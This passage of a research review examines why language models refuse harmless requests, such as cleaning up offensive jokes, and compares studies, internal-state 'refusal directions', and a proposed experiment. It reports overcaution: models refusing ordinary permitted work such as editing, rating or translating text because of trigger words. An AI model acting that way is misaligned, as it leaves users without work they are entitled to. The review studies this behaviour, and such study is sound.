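A single word can make a model refuse a request, even if the word has nothing to do with it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took 130 harmful requests that eight small open-weight models had all answered and added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In one model, refusals rose even for words that it could identify, in a separate chat, as accidental insertions.

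Those requests were harmful, so more refusals were arguably an improvement. But refusals also increased for harmless requests. The researchers took 20 that one model almost never refused and added the words that affected it most. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words added. Slurs were among the words with the strongest effects, so a model might refuse to edit a joke that contains a slur even when the user wants the slur removed.

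Editing a joke is a somewhat different situation, however. In 98.6% of the refusals of those harmless requests, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted. A user who pastes in a joke for editing usually makes clear which part is the instruction and which is the joke, so a model may be able to keep them apart. Maskey and colleagues' word-shuffling task suggests that it sometimes can, because the model almost never refused even though the alarming words were in both the request and the expected reply.

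Swear words mattered less in the refusals that Im and colleagues studied, but the two findings are compatible if slurs and the names of groups make models more likely to refuse than ordinary swearing does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the openly harmful terms from a request, while keeping its structure, changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

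Models may also refuse tasks in which the reply could hardly offend anyone. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) includes a task in which models rate how offensive texts are. When the instructions gave the models the most freedom in how to respond, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40%. The idea that models judge a request by the output it calls for doesn't explain these refusals, since a rating is harmless. These are older models, though, and refusals varied a lot with the wording of the instructions.

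### How models represent harm and refusal

If a model refuses to clean up a joke, it may have misjudged the request as harmful, or it may have recognised the request as harmless and refused anyway. Researchers can investigate this by examining the long list of numbers that a model computes at each point in a text, known as its internal state. They average the states for two kinds of request and subtract one average from the other:

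*v* = mean(harmful requests) − mean(harmless requests)

The result, *v*, is called a direction. Adding it to the state for a harmless request should make the model process that request more like a harmful one. Researchers can calculate a refusal direction in the same way, from requests the model refuses and requests it accepts.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal states of versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 at two points, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers that the user doesn't see. They used harmful and harmless requests, some of which the model had wrongly accepted or refused. At the end of the instruction, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so a harmless request that the model went on to refuse resembled other harmless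 requests. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same request resembled the other refused ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions had different effects. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the model's internal state along the harmfulness direction, the model tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". When they pushed it along the refusal direction, the model generally kept answering "No", although the same push made it refuse harmless requests when the question wasn't added.

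The researchers summarized *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining a task. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words typical of refusals. This weakens any claim that they found a general concept of declining, but not their finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

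*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a later study of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, also found the two directions to be largely separate. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16.

Maskey and colleagues examined whether mistaken refusals resemble justified ones internally. In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction captured 80% of the variation between tasks for refusals of harmful requests but only 47% for mistaken refusals. This suggests that mistaken refusals depend more on the task. The gap was only 4 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 6 in Gemma 3 4B, so of the three models, the evidence is strong only for Llama.

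These findings make it plausible that a model sometimes refuses a harmless edit because of a learned association, without representing the edit as harmful. That would fit the training-data and toxic-words explanations, which both involve such associations. But none of these studies compared writing a joke with editing one, and most used small models.

### How well the explanations fit the evidence

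No single explanation accounts for all the main findings.

| Finding | Fits | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 cleaned up jokes on topics it declined to joke about (Horvitz and colleagues) | Policy, training data, output | Toxic words |
| Nine models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of requests to detoxify posts (Im and colleagues) | Toxic words | Policy, training data, output |
| Models often refused harmless jokes about certain groups (Kim and colleagues) | Training data | Policy, output |
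| Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused to shuffle the words of sensitive texts (Maskey and colleagues) | Policy, training data | Toxic words |
| Models produced harmful text in 51% of translations but only 7% of new posts on the same topics (Chu and colleagues) | Policy, training data | Output, toxic words |

The last finding is weaker than it looks, because a model can write a harmless post on a hateful topic without refusing anything.

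The training-data explanation fits the most findings, but partly because people without access to the training examples can attribute almost any pattern of refusals to them. Even the refusals to detoxify could come from training, if the examples taught models to associate the names of certain groups with refusing.

The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of training data and toxic words. Models may learn to refuse based on both the kind of request and the kind of content. An instruction to remove humour would then make a refusal less likely, while a vicious attack on a religious group would make one more likely. This could explain why GPT-4 readily edited the Columbia team's jokes, few of which were very offensive, while other models refused many of the hateful posts that Im and colleagues used. OpenAI's newer training presumably adds a third influence by rewarding replies that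 are clean and useful.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would use the same jokes for all five requests and test several current models. The jokes should range from mild ones about professions to ones that demean protected groups. For the generation request, researchers could ask for a new joke with the same subject and target as the original. No request should include worked examples, since those may have made GPT-4 more likely to edit in the Columbia experiment.

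Each request would need several wordings, because a model may refuse one and accept another. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues against relying on one wording in safety tests generally. A model's replies also vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers should repeat each request, perhaps ten times, as Zhang and colleagues did. With 100 jokes, five requests, three wordings, ten attempts and six models, this comes to 90,000 replies, slightly fewer than the roughly 110,000 that Chu and colleagues collected.

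Researchers should score refusal and toxicity separately. *Single Canonical Prompts* similarly asks a judge model whether a reply refuses and, separately, whether it contains usable harmful material. For jokes, the second question would be how offensive the reply is. A model that softens a translation without saying so would then count as neither refusing nor doing what the user asked. People who speak both languages should check a sample of the translations, since automatic toxicity scores are less reliable in some languages. Recording filter blocks separately from the model's refusals would also help.

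The predictions differ most for three of the requests:

- **Remove the offence.** Only toxic words predict a refusal.
- **Make it harsher.** Only training data predicts agreement.
- **Translate the joke.** Policy and training data predict a faithful translation, while output predicts a refusal or a softened version.

Researchers could test the effect of toxic words more directly by repeating the request for a new joke with the original joke pasted above it. The task would be the same, but the request would now contain the toxic text. If refusals rose, the text would be at least partly responsible.

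The analysis should also distinguish a model that tells good requests from bad ones from a model that simply refuses a lot. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, do this with two measures from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher *d′* means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

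Suppose one model refuses 90% of requests to write hateful jokes and 10% of requests to clean them up, while another refuses 99% and 40%. The models distinguish the two kinds of request about equally well (*d′* is about 2.6 for both). The second refuses four times as many clean-up requests because it is more inclined to refuse in general (*c* is about −1.0, compared with 0 for the first).

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different standing instructions, such as to answer directly or to refuse anything harmful. The instructions had a much larger effect on how readily the models refused than on how well they separated safe requests from unsafe ones. A test of joke editing should therefore keep these instructions the same for every request, or vary them deliberately. It should also give each leading commercial model far more than the 28 to 30 requests that Gupta and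 Tanwisuth could afford.
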